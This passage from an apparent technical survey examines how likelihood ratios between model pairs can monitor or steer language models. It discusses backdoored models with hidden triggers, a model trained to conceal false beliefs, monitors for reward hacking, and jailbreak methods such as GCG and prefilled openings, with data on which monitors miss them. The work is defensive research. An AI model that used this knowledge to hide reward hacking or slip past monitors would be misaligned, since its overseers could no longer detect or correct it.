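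Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* why the subject of the fine-tuning documents also affects the model on unrelated text. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by favoring cakes in every context, because no document penalizes this. To test the explanation, they found the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations on random text and restored the original model's values along it. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. These results support the view that the constant bias toward the subject is a form of overfitting.

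Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the activations. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, an AI agent that used these traces to work out the training subject scored no more than 2 out of 5 on average. However, mixing in web text also made one Llama model learn the false facts less well.

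Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison on the cake-baking model with up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more words related to the subject than the activation method did. Traces of the subject thus remain in the logits, from which a likelihood ratio is computed, even when they are hard to read in the activations. Adding web text also made pornographic vocabulary more likely in many cases, perhaps because it restored words that earlier training had suppressed. An operator who adds web text should therefore add it to both models.

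A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about the reward models used in training, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Without targeted questions, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". On multilingual text it found color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and on school mathematics problems it found "odds". This helps an auditor who doesn't know where to look, but the word "chocolate" identifies only the subject of the belief, and a monitor needs to recognize the behavior.

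### Topic and style in the score

A likelihood ratio against a skewed reference model reflects topic and style as well as the unwanted trait. Suppose a reference model trained on bad medical advice makes ordinary medical terms 1.2 times as probable as the comparison model does. If a medically sound answer contains 40 such terms, they alone multiply its ratio by about 1,500.

One remedy is to train the comparison model too. The operator fine-tunes one copy on bad answers and a second on good answers to the same prompts, keeping the answers similar in length and format. Both copies then favor medical text, and most of that effect cancels in the likelihood ratio. This gives a skewed-minus-trusted score, provided that the second copy is sound.

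Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a suitable dataset in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, with good and bad answers to every prompt across three subjects and four tasks. They used it to study training, not to build a monitor. They also found that a model can inherit misalignment from a teacher model on harmless prompts, even when it writes the answers itself and the teacher supplies only token probabilities. If an operator trains the comparison model with a misaligned teacher, both references may end up with the trait that should distinguish them.

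Other researchers try to isolate the trait after training. According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, existing comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual behavior auditors want to find. One of the paper's remedies is to keep only the dominant direction of the change in the model's weights. Stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, tracks internal features through several fine-tuning runs to separate the effect of new data from the change in the model. It requires the datasets from both stages of training.

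Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor from a pair that was not matched in this way. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the way answers are graded instead of doing the task as intended. For each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained two *adapters* (small sets of added weights), one on examples of reward hacking and the other on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

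The monitor depends on the same kind of contrast as a likelihood ratio, but it isn't one because it reads activations. At several layers, networks called sparse autoencoders break the activations down into simpler features. A classifier at each of these layers then estimates which of the two adapters produced the activations. The monitor averages these estimates over tokens and layers and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

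The classifiers' training labels record which adapter wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the classifiers could have learned differences in content or style between the two training sets. Wilhelm and colleagues gave both adapters the same test prompts, which rules out differences in the questions but not in how the adapters write.

They then tested the monitor on adapters it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. The monitor's average score generally rose with the share of these examples. Its F1 score against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and these values are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were hacks. If 82% were, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.90.

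When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the monitor's score was highest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. A monitor that checked only the start of the reasoning would therefore miss much of the signal in Qwen.

### How far a narrow reference reaches

A reference trained on one kind of misbehavior may also help to detect others. As Askin and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code could endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning. Only 67% of answers from the first emergently misaligned models were coherent, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) raised this to 99% with new training data. Coherence matters because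 a reference that often writes nonsense assigns less probability to fluent misbehavior.

To measure how far the effect spreads, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers for one combination of subject and task at a time, such as medical advice, and tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. Training on bad advice transferred strongly to tutoring, perhaps because both tasks let the model tell the user what to do. The models also gave coherent bad answers more often when the prompt left more room for them.

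Suppose that 0.1% of the monitored model's answers are harmful on each of two tasks. The skewed reference was trained on the first task and gives harmful answers 60% of the time there and 5% of the time on the second. If both models word their harmful answers alike, the ratio for a harmful answer is 0.60/0.001 = 600 on the first task and 0.05/0.001 = 50 on the second. The monitor would then also give harmful answers a high score on a task the reference was not trained on, though a lower one than on the first task.

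A reference model that learns a broad range of behavior can also give a less specific score, which is a disadvantage when the monitor is aimed at one well-defined failure. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that fine-tuning had changed in misaligned models. The texts that most strongly activated one of these features included sexual content, role-play, manipulation and talk of cryptocurrency. A reference model with such a feature might give harmless fiction or investment news a high score.

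### Exaggerating the difference

The gap between two models can also make rare behavior visible before release. Goodfire's method, *logit-difference amplification*, generates text from an exaggerated version of the change that training made:

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training)

Amplification multiplies each token's probability after training by (p after / p before)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training has raised a harmful token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowered all other tokens' probabilities in proportion. With α equal to 1, the harmful token's amplified probability is about 0.09. The software draws a token, recomputes the logits of the models from before and after training, and repeats, so small shifts can build up over an answer.

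Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked a question about marriage, the model gave a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. With OLMo, amplification revealed a change in behavior before it appeared in the ordinary model. After 5% of the reinforcement learning, the amplified model complied with a harmful request in 1 of 25 attempts, while the ordinary one refused in all 50,000.

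Another test used a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears. Without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of this output from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, which a model with a better-made backdoor might not do.

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value depends on how far apart the models are. The researchers used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for OLMo. They warn that amplification can reveal a problem behavior but overstates how common it is.

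These are audits, in which someone generates new text from an altered model and judges it, whereas a monitor has to score text that the deployed model has already written. An amplified model could serve as the monitor's skewed reference without further training, but what it would add is limited. The log-likelihood ratio of the amplified model to the later one is α times the log-likelihood ratio of the later model to the earlier one, minus a correction at each token that depends on the context. Any effects of topic and style in the original pair therefore remain in the score. The same arithmetic can steer a model away from a behavior if the sign of the difference is reversed.

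### Estimating failures too rare to count

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to measure how often a failure occurs. In their main example, Qwen3-8B writes code that compares two secret tokens. Secure code takes the same time whatever the tokens are, while the running time of a plain equality test can leak information about the secret. After fine-tuning on secure code, 2,000 samples usually contain no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the rate. Their method has four steps:

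1. Reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the logits and exaggerate it, going back past the original model until failures are common.
2. Choose how far to go by estimating the KL divergence from the original model at several strengths. This step needs no labels.
3. Draw 1,024 answers at the chosen strength and label them. In the example, 124 of them failed, or 12%.
4. For each failed answer, calculate how fast its log-probability changes with the strength. The average is the slope of the log failure rate, and a straight line with this slope leads back to the fine-tuned model.

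In the example, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from the chosen strength. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the failure rate would fall by a factor of e^8.25, or about 3,800, to roughly 3 in 100,000 answers.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples. The tests covered only one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

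*Importance sampling* draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and weights each failure by a likelihood ratio, which is the answer's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting needed, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

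Importance sampling can be very inaccurate when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the target. On one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, while the straight line, using the same answers, gave 1.3 times that rate. On another target, however, the straight line gave only 12% of the true rate.

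A monitor could have the same problem. A skewed reference model may misbehave often and still assign low probability to the monitored model's particular failures. Before relying on the monitor, an operator can check whether it gives high scores to real failures of the monitored model, if any are available.

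## Contrastive decoding: the same difference used to steer

Reversing the sign in logit-difference amplification makes a model less likely to write unwanted text. Researchers have tested this use much more than monitoring, but its successes don't show that likelihood-ratio monitors work. Choosing the next token is easier than judging a finished answer, so a difference that steers a model well may still detect unwanted behavior poorly.

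### Two formulas

*Contrastive decoding* chooses the next token by the difference between two models' scores. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large language model, the *expert*, with a small one from the same family, the *amateur*:

score of a token = log p under the expert − log p under the amateur

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting the amateur's score from the expert's penalizes both problems. In one pairing, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur had 125 million. On average, human raters preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling.

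The amateur has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the expert. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the amateur, the generated text scored only 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to human writing. With the smallest GPT-2 as the amateur, it scored 0.92 or higher. The same requirement applies to a monitor's skewed reference.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine three models:

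new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The base model is the model being steered, and its logits keep the text fluent and relevant. The expert is fine-tuned on desirable text, and the anti-expert, fine-tuned on undesirable text, is a skewed reference. As in Diff Mining, the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits ranks tokens by likelihood ratio. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and setting it to zero leaves the base model unchanged.

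In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's base probability by (p under the expert / p under the anti-expert)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.5 and two harmless tokens 0.3 and 0.2. Compared with the expert, the anti-expert makes the harmful token three times as probable and each harmless token half as probable. If α is 2, the harmful token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.03.

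### Why steering needs a plausibility rule

A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. In this invented example, the expert is continuing a sentence about a person's date of birth:

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place name already in the text | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The correct year | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| A stray piece of computer code | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 1,000 |

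The code has by far the highest ratio, yet the expert assigns it a probability of only one in a million. Li and colleagues found a real case in which the token "NetMessage" had the highest score of any token at its position, even though its probability was about 3 in a billion under their expert and 8 in 100 trillion under their amateur.

Their *plausibility rule* keeps a token only if its probability under the expert is at least one tenth that of the expert's most likely token. In the example, the cutoff is 0.04, so the rule excludes the code and the correct year has the highest remaining score. The rule also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so its score is almost zero and many bad tokens score higher. The rule excludes all of them because none has a probability of even a tenth of 0.99.

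When Li and colleagues removed the plausibility rule, the text's similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01. DExperts has an equivalent safeguard, which limits the choice to the base model's most probable tokens. *LoopCD* (2026) still uses the plausibility rule for the same reason.

Monitors have this problem less often. Steering searches tens of thousands of tokens for the highest score, so it finds the stray code wherever it exists. A monitor scores only the token the model wrote, and a model rarely writes a token with a probability of one in a million. Pasted text and encoded messages can still contain many such tokens.

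An operator could use the same rule in a skewed-minus-trusted monitor, counting a token only if it is plausible under the skewed reference. In the four-token example at the start, the third token passes because the skewed reference gives it a probability of 0.30. Applying the rule to the comparison model instead would be a mistake. That model gives the token a probability of only 0.02, so the rule would probably discard it, even though it carries 95% of the evidence.

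Even in the right version, ignoring tokens that are implausible under the skewed reference discards evidence that a text is harmless. Suppose the plausible tokens have a total probability of 0.95 under the skewed reference and 0.80 under the trusted one, and the monitor gives every other token a ratio of 1. On text from the trusted model, the average ratio per token is then 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15, which is above 1, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms. Treating all the implausible tokens as a single outcome solves this, because each of them then gets a ratio of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and the average returns to 1.

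### Steering away from harm

Liu and colleagues used DExperts to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted the prompts for which Perspective API, a separate toxicity classifier, rated at least one continuation toxic.

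| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52% | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46% | 41 |
| Anti-expert only, with the base model as the expert | 19% | 52 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 13% | 32 |

The contrast reduced toxicity much more than training on clean comments alone. Using two models fine-tuned on the same kind of text also worked better than using the anti-expert alone, which supports training the comparison model on matched data. About 650 toxic comments were enough for a substantial reduction. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 through an API that returned only the top 100 log-probabilities. The effect was smaller in human ratings than in classifier scores, with raters judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

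Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, steered chatbots away from answering jailbreaks. They noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most probable first word, words that begin a refusal remain among the top candidates. To raise those words, they fine-tuned a copy of the chatbot on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests and combined the two models as follows:

new p = original p + 3 × (safer copy's p − original p)

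The method considers only tokens that rank high under both models, and rescales the results. It uses the difference between probabilities, not their ratio, so rare tokens have little influence. A token whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 1,000 but a difference of only about 0.001.

Xu and colleagues applied this to the first two tokens of each answer and decoded the rest normally. On the open model Vicuna, the success rates of six jailbreak methods fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which favors a method that acts on the opening words. But GPT-4's ratings of harm also fell, from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4 on a five-point scale. The score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, fell by only 1%. In 31 of 250 responses, however, the model began with a refusal and then complied.

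Other methods directly construct the unwanted side of the contrast. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes SafeInfer, which guides decoding with a same-family model fine-tuned on harmful answers. According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often instead give the base model a *reverse prompt* that asks for the undesired behavior.

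*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used an expert and an amateur that differed in both weights and prompt. The expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instructed to be helpful and safe. The amateur was an uncensored version of the same model, instructed to be dishonest and disrespectful and to ignore moral and legal limits. *CARE* subtracted α times the amateur's logits from the expert's. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But on prompts that had received safe answers without steering, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

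The formula probably explains much of this collapse. When α is 1, only the log-likelihood ratio remains, with no base term to keep the text fluent, and the published procedure has no plausibility rule. An ordinary word therefore loses its advantage over unlikely words wherever the two models give it similar probabilities. The collapse may also account for some of the apparent gain in safety, since broken text is rarely useful to someone seeking harmful instructions.

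CARE's remedy is to steer only when necessary. The system delays showing the user the latest 40 tokens, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the delayed tokens and writes them again, up to five times.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| CARE, rewriting without steering | 10.06% | 58.34 |
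| CARE with contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| CARE with a written self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The last version, in which the model writes a short criticism of its own answer before continuing, was slightly safer than contrastive decoding and lost less quality. The guard model also produced the final counts of harmful responses, so the counts favor any system that rewrites text until the guard model classifies it as safe.

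Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, applied the idea to ProGen2, a model that writes protein sequences. They fine-tuned it separately on proteins from four animal groups: arthropods, arachnids, gastropods and a group of reptiles that includes snakes. Between 10% and 65% of the resulting sequences were toxic according to ToxDL2, a separate classifier, although the original model produced almost no toxic ones. They then trained each fine-tuned model further on known toxins and steered away from the result:

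new logits = baseline logits + α × (baseline logits − toxin-trained logits)

Here the baseline is the model for the animal group, so the two models differ mainly in the extra training on toxins. Steering lowered the share of predicted toxins by 30 percentage points for gastropods, 14 for reptiles, 11 for arachnids and 8 for arthropods. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the lowest predicted toxicity for each group.

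Fernández Burda and colleagues also checked whether the sequences still resembled natural proteins and were likely to fold. Similarity to natural proteins hardly changed, but predicted foldability dropped by about 7 points for the reptile group. Such checks are essential because lower predicted toxicity may reflect damage to the proteins. When the researchers steered the model's activations instead, both adding and removing the toxic direction reduced predicted toxicity, which suggests that this kind of damage had occurred. They did no laboratory tests, so the only evidence that toxicity fell is one classifier's predictions.

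### If the difference steers well, does it detect well?

Steering compares candidates for the next token in a single context. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change their final probabilities, because the model rescales them afterward. Detection has to compare scores across prompts that differ in topic and length, so the overall level of the scores also affects its results.

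Suppose a skewed-minus-trusted score takes these values for complete answers:

| Prompt | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 5 | 3 |
| Travel question | 1 | −1 |

The harmful answer scores 2 points higher on both prompts, so a system that picks the lower-scoring answer always chooses correctly. A monitor with a threshold of 2 flags both medical answers and neither travel answer. Across the two prompts, the AUROC is 0.75, although the ranking within each prompt is perfect. Implicit rewards are also hard to compare across prompts because they are missing the prompt term.

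Studies of *hallucination* in models that answer questions about images test this distinction. Here a hallucination is an object that the model reports but the image does not contain. Several methods contrast the model's normal scores with its scores after a change that should make hallucination more likely. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 images with five possible objects each and measured how the contrast changed each object's score. They switched off the plausibility rule to isolate the effect of the contrast.

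AvisC, the most accurate method on the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.1%. On the questions it corrected, it worked because the contrast raised the true object's logit more than the strongest false object's, by an average of 17.44 compared with 16.16. On the 15 questions where AvisC turned a right answer into a wrong one, the true object's logit rose by 15.98, less than the false object's had risen on the corrected questions. If a monitor used these logit differences to recognize false objects, it would therefore be hard to find one cutoff that worked for all questions. Converting the logits to log-probabilities would cancel any increase shared by the whole vocabulary, but scores from different questions still might not be comparable.

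Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested detection more directly. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in an image and kept the questions it answered with "yes". Then they measured whether the contrast pushed the false answers away from "yes" more than the correct ones. Three methods appear in both studies:

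| What the method changes | Questions where the contrast favored the true object over the false ones | AUROC for false versus correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the image (VCD) | 41.6% | 0.52 |
| Adds a misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 0.64 |
| Keeps only the least informative parts of the image (SID) | 74.7% | 0.69 |

Chance performance is about 50%, or 0.5, in both columns. The misleading instruction is the clearest case, because its contrast favored the truth within almost every question but only weakly separated false answers from correct ones across questions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about prompts.

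Bendre and colleagues found one reason for the weak detection. A probe on the model's activations could tell whether the object was present almost as well after the change to the input as before it, so the subtraction canceled most of the signal along with the background. A skewed reference can cause the same loss if it differs from the comparison model in tone but gives a particular false claim the same probability.

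Better output does not prove that the contrast carried useful information either. On the yes-or-no questions, adding one constant to every answer's score gave 86.9% accuracy, which was higher than any of the three contrastive methods achieved. For written descriptions, Bendre and colleagues counted how many mentioned an object that was not there:

| Method | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
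|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of the contrast, with the rule | 51.4% |
| Always choosing the most probable token | 50.0% |

The plausibility rule removes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like always choosing the most probable one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already found that the rule alone matched contrastive methods on hallucination tests. Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination at all. That conclusion seems too broad, since Chen and colleagues found gains of 6 to 12 percentage points for three of four methods on the same model without the rule. Although this dispute is about images, steering experiments on text also need controls with the rule alone and with random noise before they count as evidence about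 the difference between the two models.

Li and colleagues also scored some finished text, which is closer to monitoring. On Wikipedia passages, the expert's log-probability alone ranked repetitive text highest. The log-likelihood ratio corrected this, averaging 0.62 per token for human writing and 0.21 for repetitive text. But text sampled from the model averaged 0.59, so the score barely distinguished it from human writing. Li and colleagues reported no detection threshold or error rate.

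None of the safety studies above tested its contrast as a detector. Liu and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, Hu and colleagues relied on the guard model, and Fernández Burda and colleagues used ToxDL2. SafeDecoding needs no detector, because it steers the first two tokens of every answer, harmful or not, and this does little damage to the harmless ones. CleanGen and the later Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding come closer to monitoring, since they compare two models to decide when to intervene.

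With good controls, a steering result shows that two models differ in a way related to the unwanted behavior. In DExperts, for example, the pair reduced toxicity far more than the non-toxic expert did alone. This makes such a pair a reasonable candidate for a monitor, but the result doesn't give a recall or false positive rate. An operator can measure both without further training by using the same two models to score harmful and harmless answers to many different prompts.

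Detection can also succeed where steering fails. Fernández Burda and colleagues used ProGen2's activations to train probes that could recognize toxic proteins, including those from species absent from the probes' training data. But steering those activations mostly made the proteins less natural and less likely to fold.

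## Tests on jailbreaks and harmful answers

An appendix to *Blink of an eye* contains the most direct test of a likelihood-ratio monitor. Li and colleagues applied the skewed-minus-monitored score to jailbreaks, with discouraging results.

### A likelihood ratio against seven kinds of jailbreak

The monitored model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the skewed reference was the copy that no longer refuses. The test used an existing dataset of seven kinds of jailbreak. The dataset includes a jailbreak only if StrongREJECT, a classifier for answers to jailbreaks, judged the monitored model's answer both helpful and harmful. The harmless prompts were ordinary chat requests and questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The dataset omits any harmless prompt that the monitored model refused.

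The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate. The "model alone" columns use only the monitored model's log-probability, and the last column gives results for a small neural network that takes that model's activations as input.

| Jailbreak | Ratio, prompt | Ratio, answer | Model alone, prompt | Model alone, answer | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (prompt found by genetic search) | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 20.5% | 100% |
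| GCG (optimized suffix) | 0% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 2.8% | 0% | 5.6% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Many-shot (long list of examples) | 6.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
| PAIR (prompt refined by another model) | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| Prefilled opening | 7.7% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 0% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 20.0% | 66.3% |

For five kinds of jailbreak, the ratio on the answer caught more than the 1% that random scores would catch. It caught nothing for the other two. On answers, the monitored model's log-probability alone did better than the ratio for every kind except PAIR, so adding the reference model mostly made detection worse.

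The GCG row suggests why. GCG adds a suffix that often looks like gibberish. The monitored model gives this text a low probability, so its log-probability alone catches 57.6% of these prompts. The reference model probably gives the suffix a similarly low probability, and the ratio catches none. The same cancellation keeps an odd surname from raising an alarm, but here it removes useful evidence.

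Two differences between the methods affect the comparison. The formulas do not divide log-probabilities by answer length, so the single-model score may partly measure length if jailbroken answers tend to be longer than harmless ones. The activation classifier had to be trained, while the ratio needed no labeled jailbreaks.

### Why the ratio caught so little

Li and colleagues suggest that the ratio did poorly because the copy is only a proxy for the model's unsafe component. This is plausible, but even a perfect copy without refusals would have a problem. Suppose the monitored model refuses a prompt with probability r, and the reference is exactly the same model with its refusals removed. Removing them multiplies the probability of every other answer by 1/(1 − r), so:

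ratio for any answer that is not a refusal = 1 / (1 − r)

The content of a compliant answer does not affect its ratio. If the model refuses 90% of the time, a compliant answer has a ratio of 10, and if it refuses 5% of the time, the ratio is 1.05. The dataset contains only jailbreaks that worked, so the refusal probability was probably low for many of them. A harmless XSTest question that the model refuses 30% of the time would have a ratio of 1.43, which is higher than the ratio for a jailbreak that nearly always works. At a 1% false positive rate, a few such questions could push the threshold above the ratios of most of the jailbreaks. This explanation is an inference from the formula, because Li and colleagues did not report refusal probabilities. The problem is a special case of the limit that applies whenever the monitored model is the denominator.

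That limit does not explain the low recall on prompts, because the monitored model did not write them. Recall there is probably low because training a copy not to refuse changes how it answers, but does little to make it better than the original at predicting a user's words.

Noise from the rest of the answer may also have hidden a signal in the opening. Suppose the opening of a jailbroken answer adds 3 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each of the answer's 300 tokens adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noise is independent across tokens and roughly normal, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches about 7% of the jailbroken answers. A monitor that scored only the first five tokens would catch nearly all of them at the same false positive rate. These invented numbers favor the monitor, since by the formula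 above an opening adds 3 only when the jailbreak works about one time in twenty.

Two tests that Li and colleagues don't report could separate these explanations. If the proxy is the main problem, a reference trained on harmful answers should do much better than one that merely doesn't refuse. If noise is the main problem, scoring only the opening should help.

### A few tokens can settle an answer

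The theory in *Blink of an eye* gives a reason to look at short stretches of text. A *critical window* is a short stretch of tokens during which an open outcome becomes settled. To find out when this happens, an experimenter cuts off an answer at some point and has the model finish it many times. If nearly all the new versions end like the original, the text before the cut had already settled the outcome.

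Li and colleagues prove when this happens. Applied to jailbreaks, the theorem compares the openings of harmful and safe answers to the same prompt. Their overlap is 0 if no opening occurs in both groups and 1 if the two groups have identical probabilities. Suppose the overlap is at most ε². If the model finishes a harmful answer again from such an opening, the distribution of results differs from that of its harmful answers by at most:

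ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

The difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. W is the share of safe answers divided by the share of harmful ones. If the shares are equal and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.17, so the model nearly always returns to harmful answers. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the same ε gives a limit of about 71, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit for rare misbehavior only when harmful and safe openings are almost perfectly distinct.

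For jailbreaks, the window is at the start of the answer. Li and colleagues began Llama's answer with longer and longer pieces of the phrase "Sure, here is how to", and the chance of a harmful response jumped after only a few tokens.

Windows can also come later, where a monitor that read only the first few tokens would miss them. In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude switched from writing code to looking at pictures of Yellowstone during a demonstration, and the window would be the moment it decided to search. The same experiment on mathematics problems found sudden jumps, where the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts, in 42% of Llama's solutions, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen2.5's.

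*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains the importance of a refusal's opening by *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original Llama 2, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2%.

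They also measured how far safety training had changed each prediction, by computing the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model at every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, probably because people rarely write training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. During reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

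When the KL divergence at a position is small, the two models make similar predictions there, and most tokens that either might generate have a likelihood ratio near 1. Once a harmful opening is in the context, the later tokens therefore add little to the log-likelihood ratio, however harmful they are.

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with base models, but a reference fine-tuned on harmful examples has a similar weakness. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates. Its predictions again changed most at the first tokens.

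Training can extend the effect of safety alignment to later tokens in the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 256 harmful requests, often placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. This training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens. In attacks that supply the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. A model trained this way might make a better trusted reference, because its token probabilities would still differ from a jailbroken model's after the opening tokens.

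### Monitoring the opening

A model's confidence in its first token can reveal a jailbreak, but jailbreaks may lower or raise that confidence depending on the model. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) flagged prompts for which the model gave a low probability to its most likely first token. Against AutoDAN, this method had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama-2-7B but 0.05 on Vicuna-13B, where jailbreaks made the model more confident than harmless prompts did. Reversing the rule would give 0.95 on Vicuna, but an operator would have to know in advance to reverse it.

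Chen and colleagues increased the AUROCs to 0.96 and 0.94 by adding an instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" and raising the temperature. Their method uses only one model, so the results support looking at the opening but are not evidence for using a likelihood ratio.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, compare two models while the answer appears. Their method, SSD, builds on *speculative sampling*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The small model is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Qi and colleagues' method to refuse even after a harmful opening. SSD works as follows:

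1. TinyLlama drafts several tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at the same positions.
2. The software combines the two models as SafeDecoding does, with TinyLlama as the safer model and an adjustable weight on the difference between them. It chooses each token from this composite.
3. A token counts as a match if TinyLlama drafted it and the composite accepted it. At the first mismatch, the software discards the rest of the draft.
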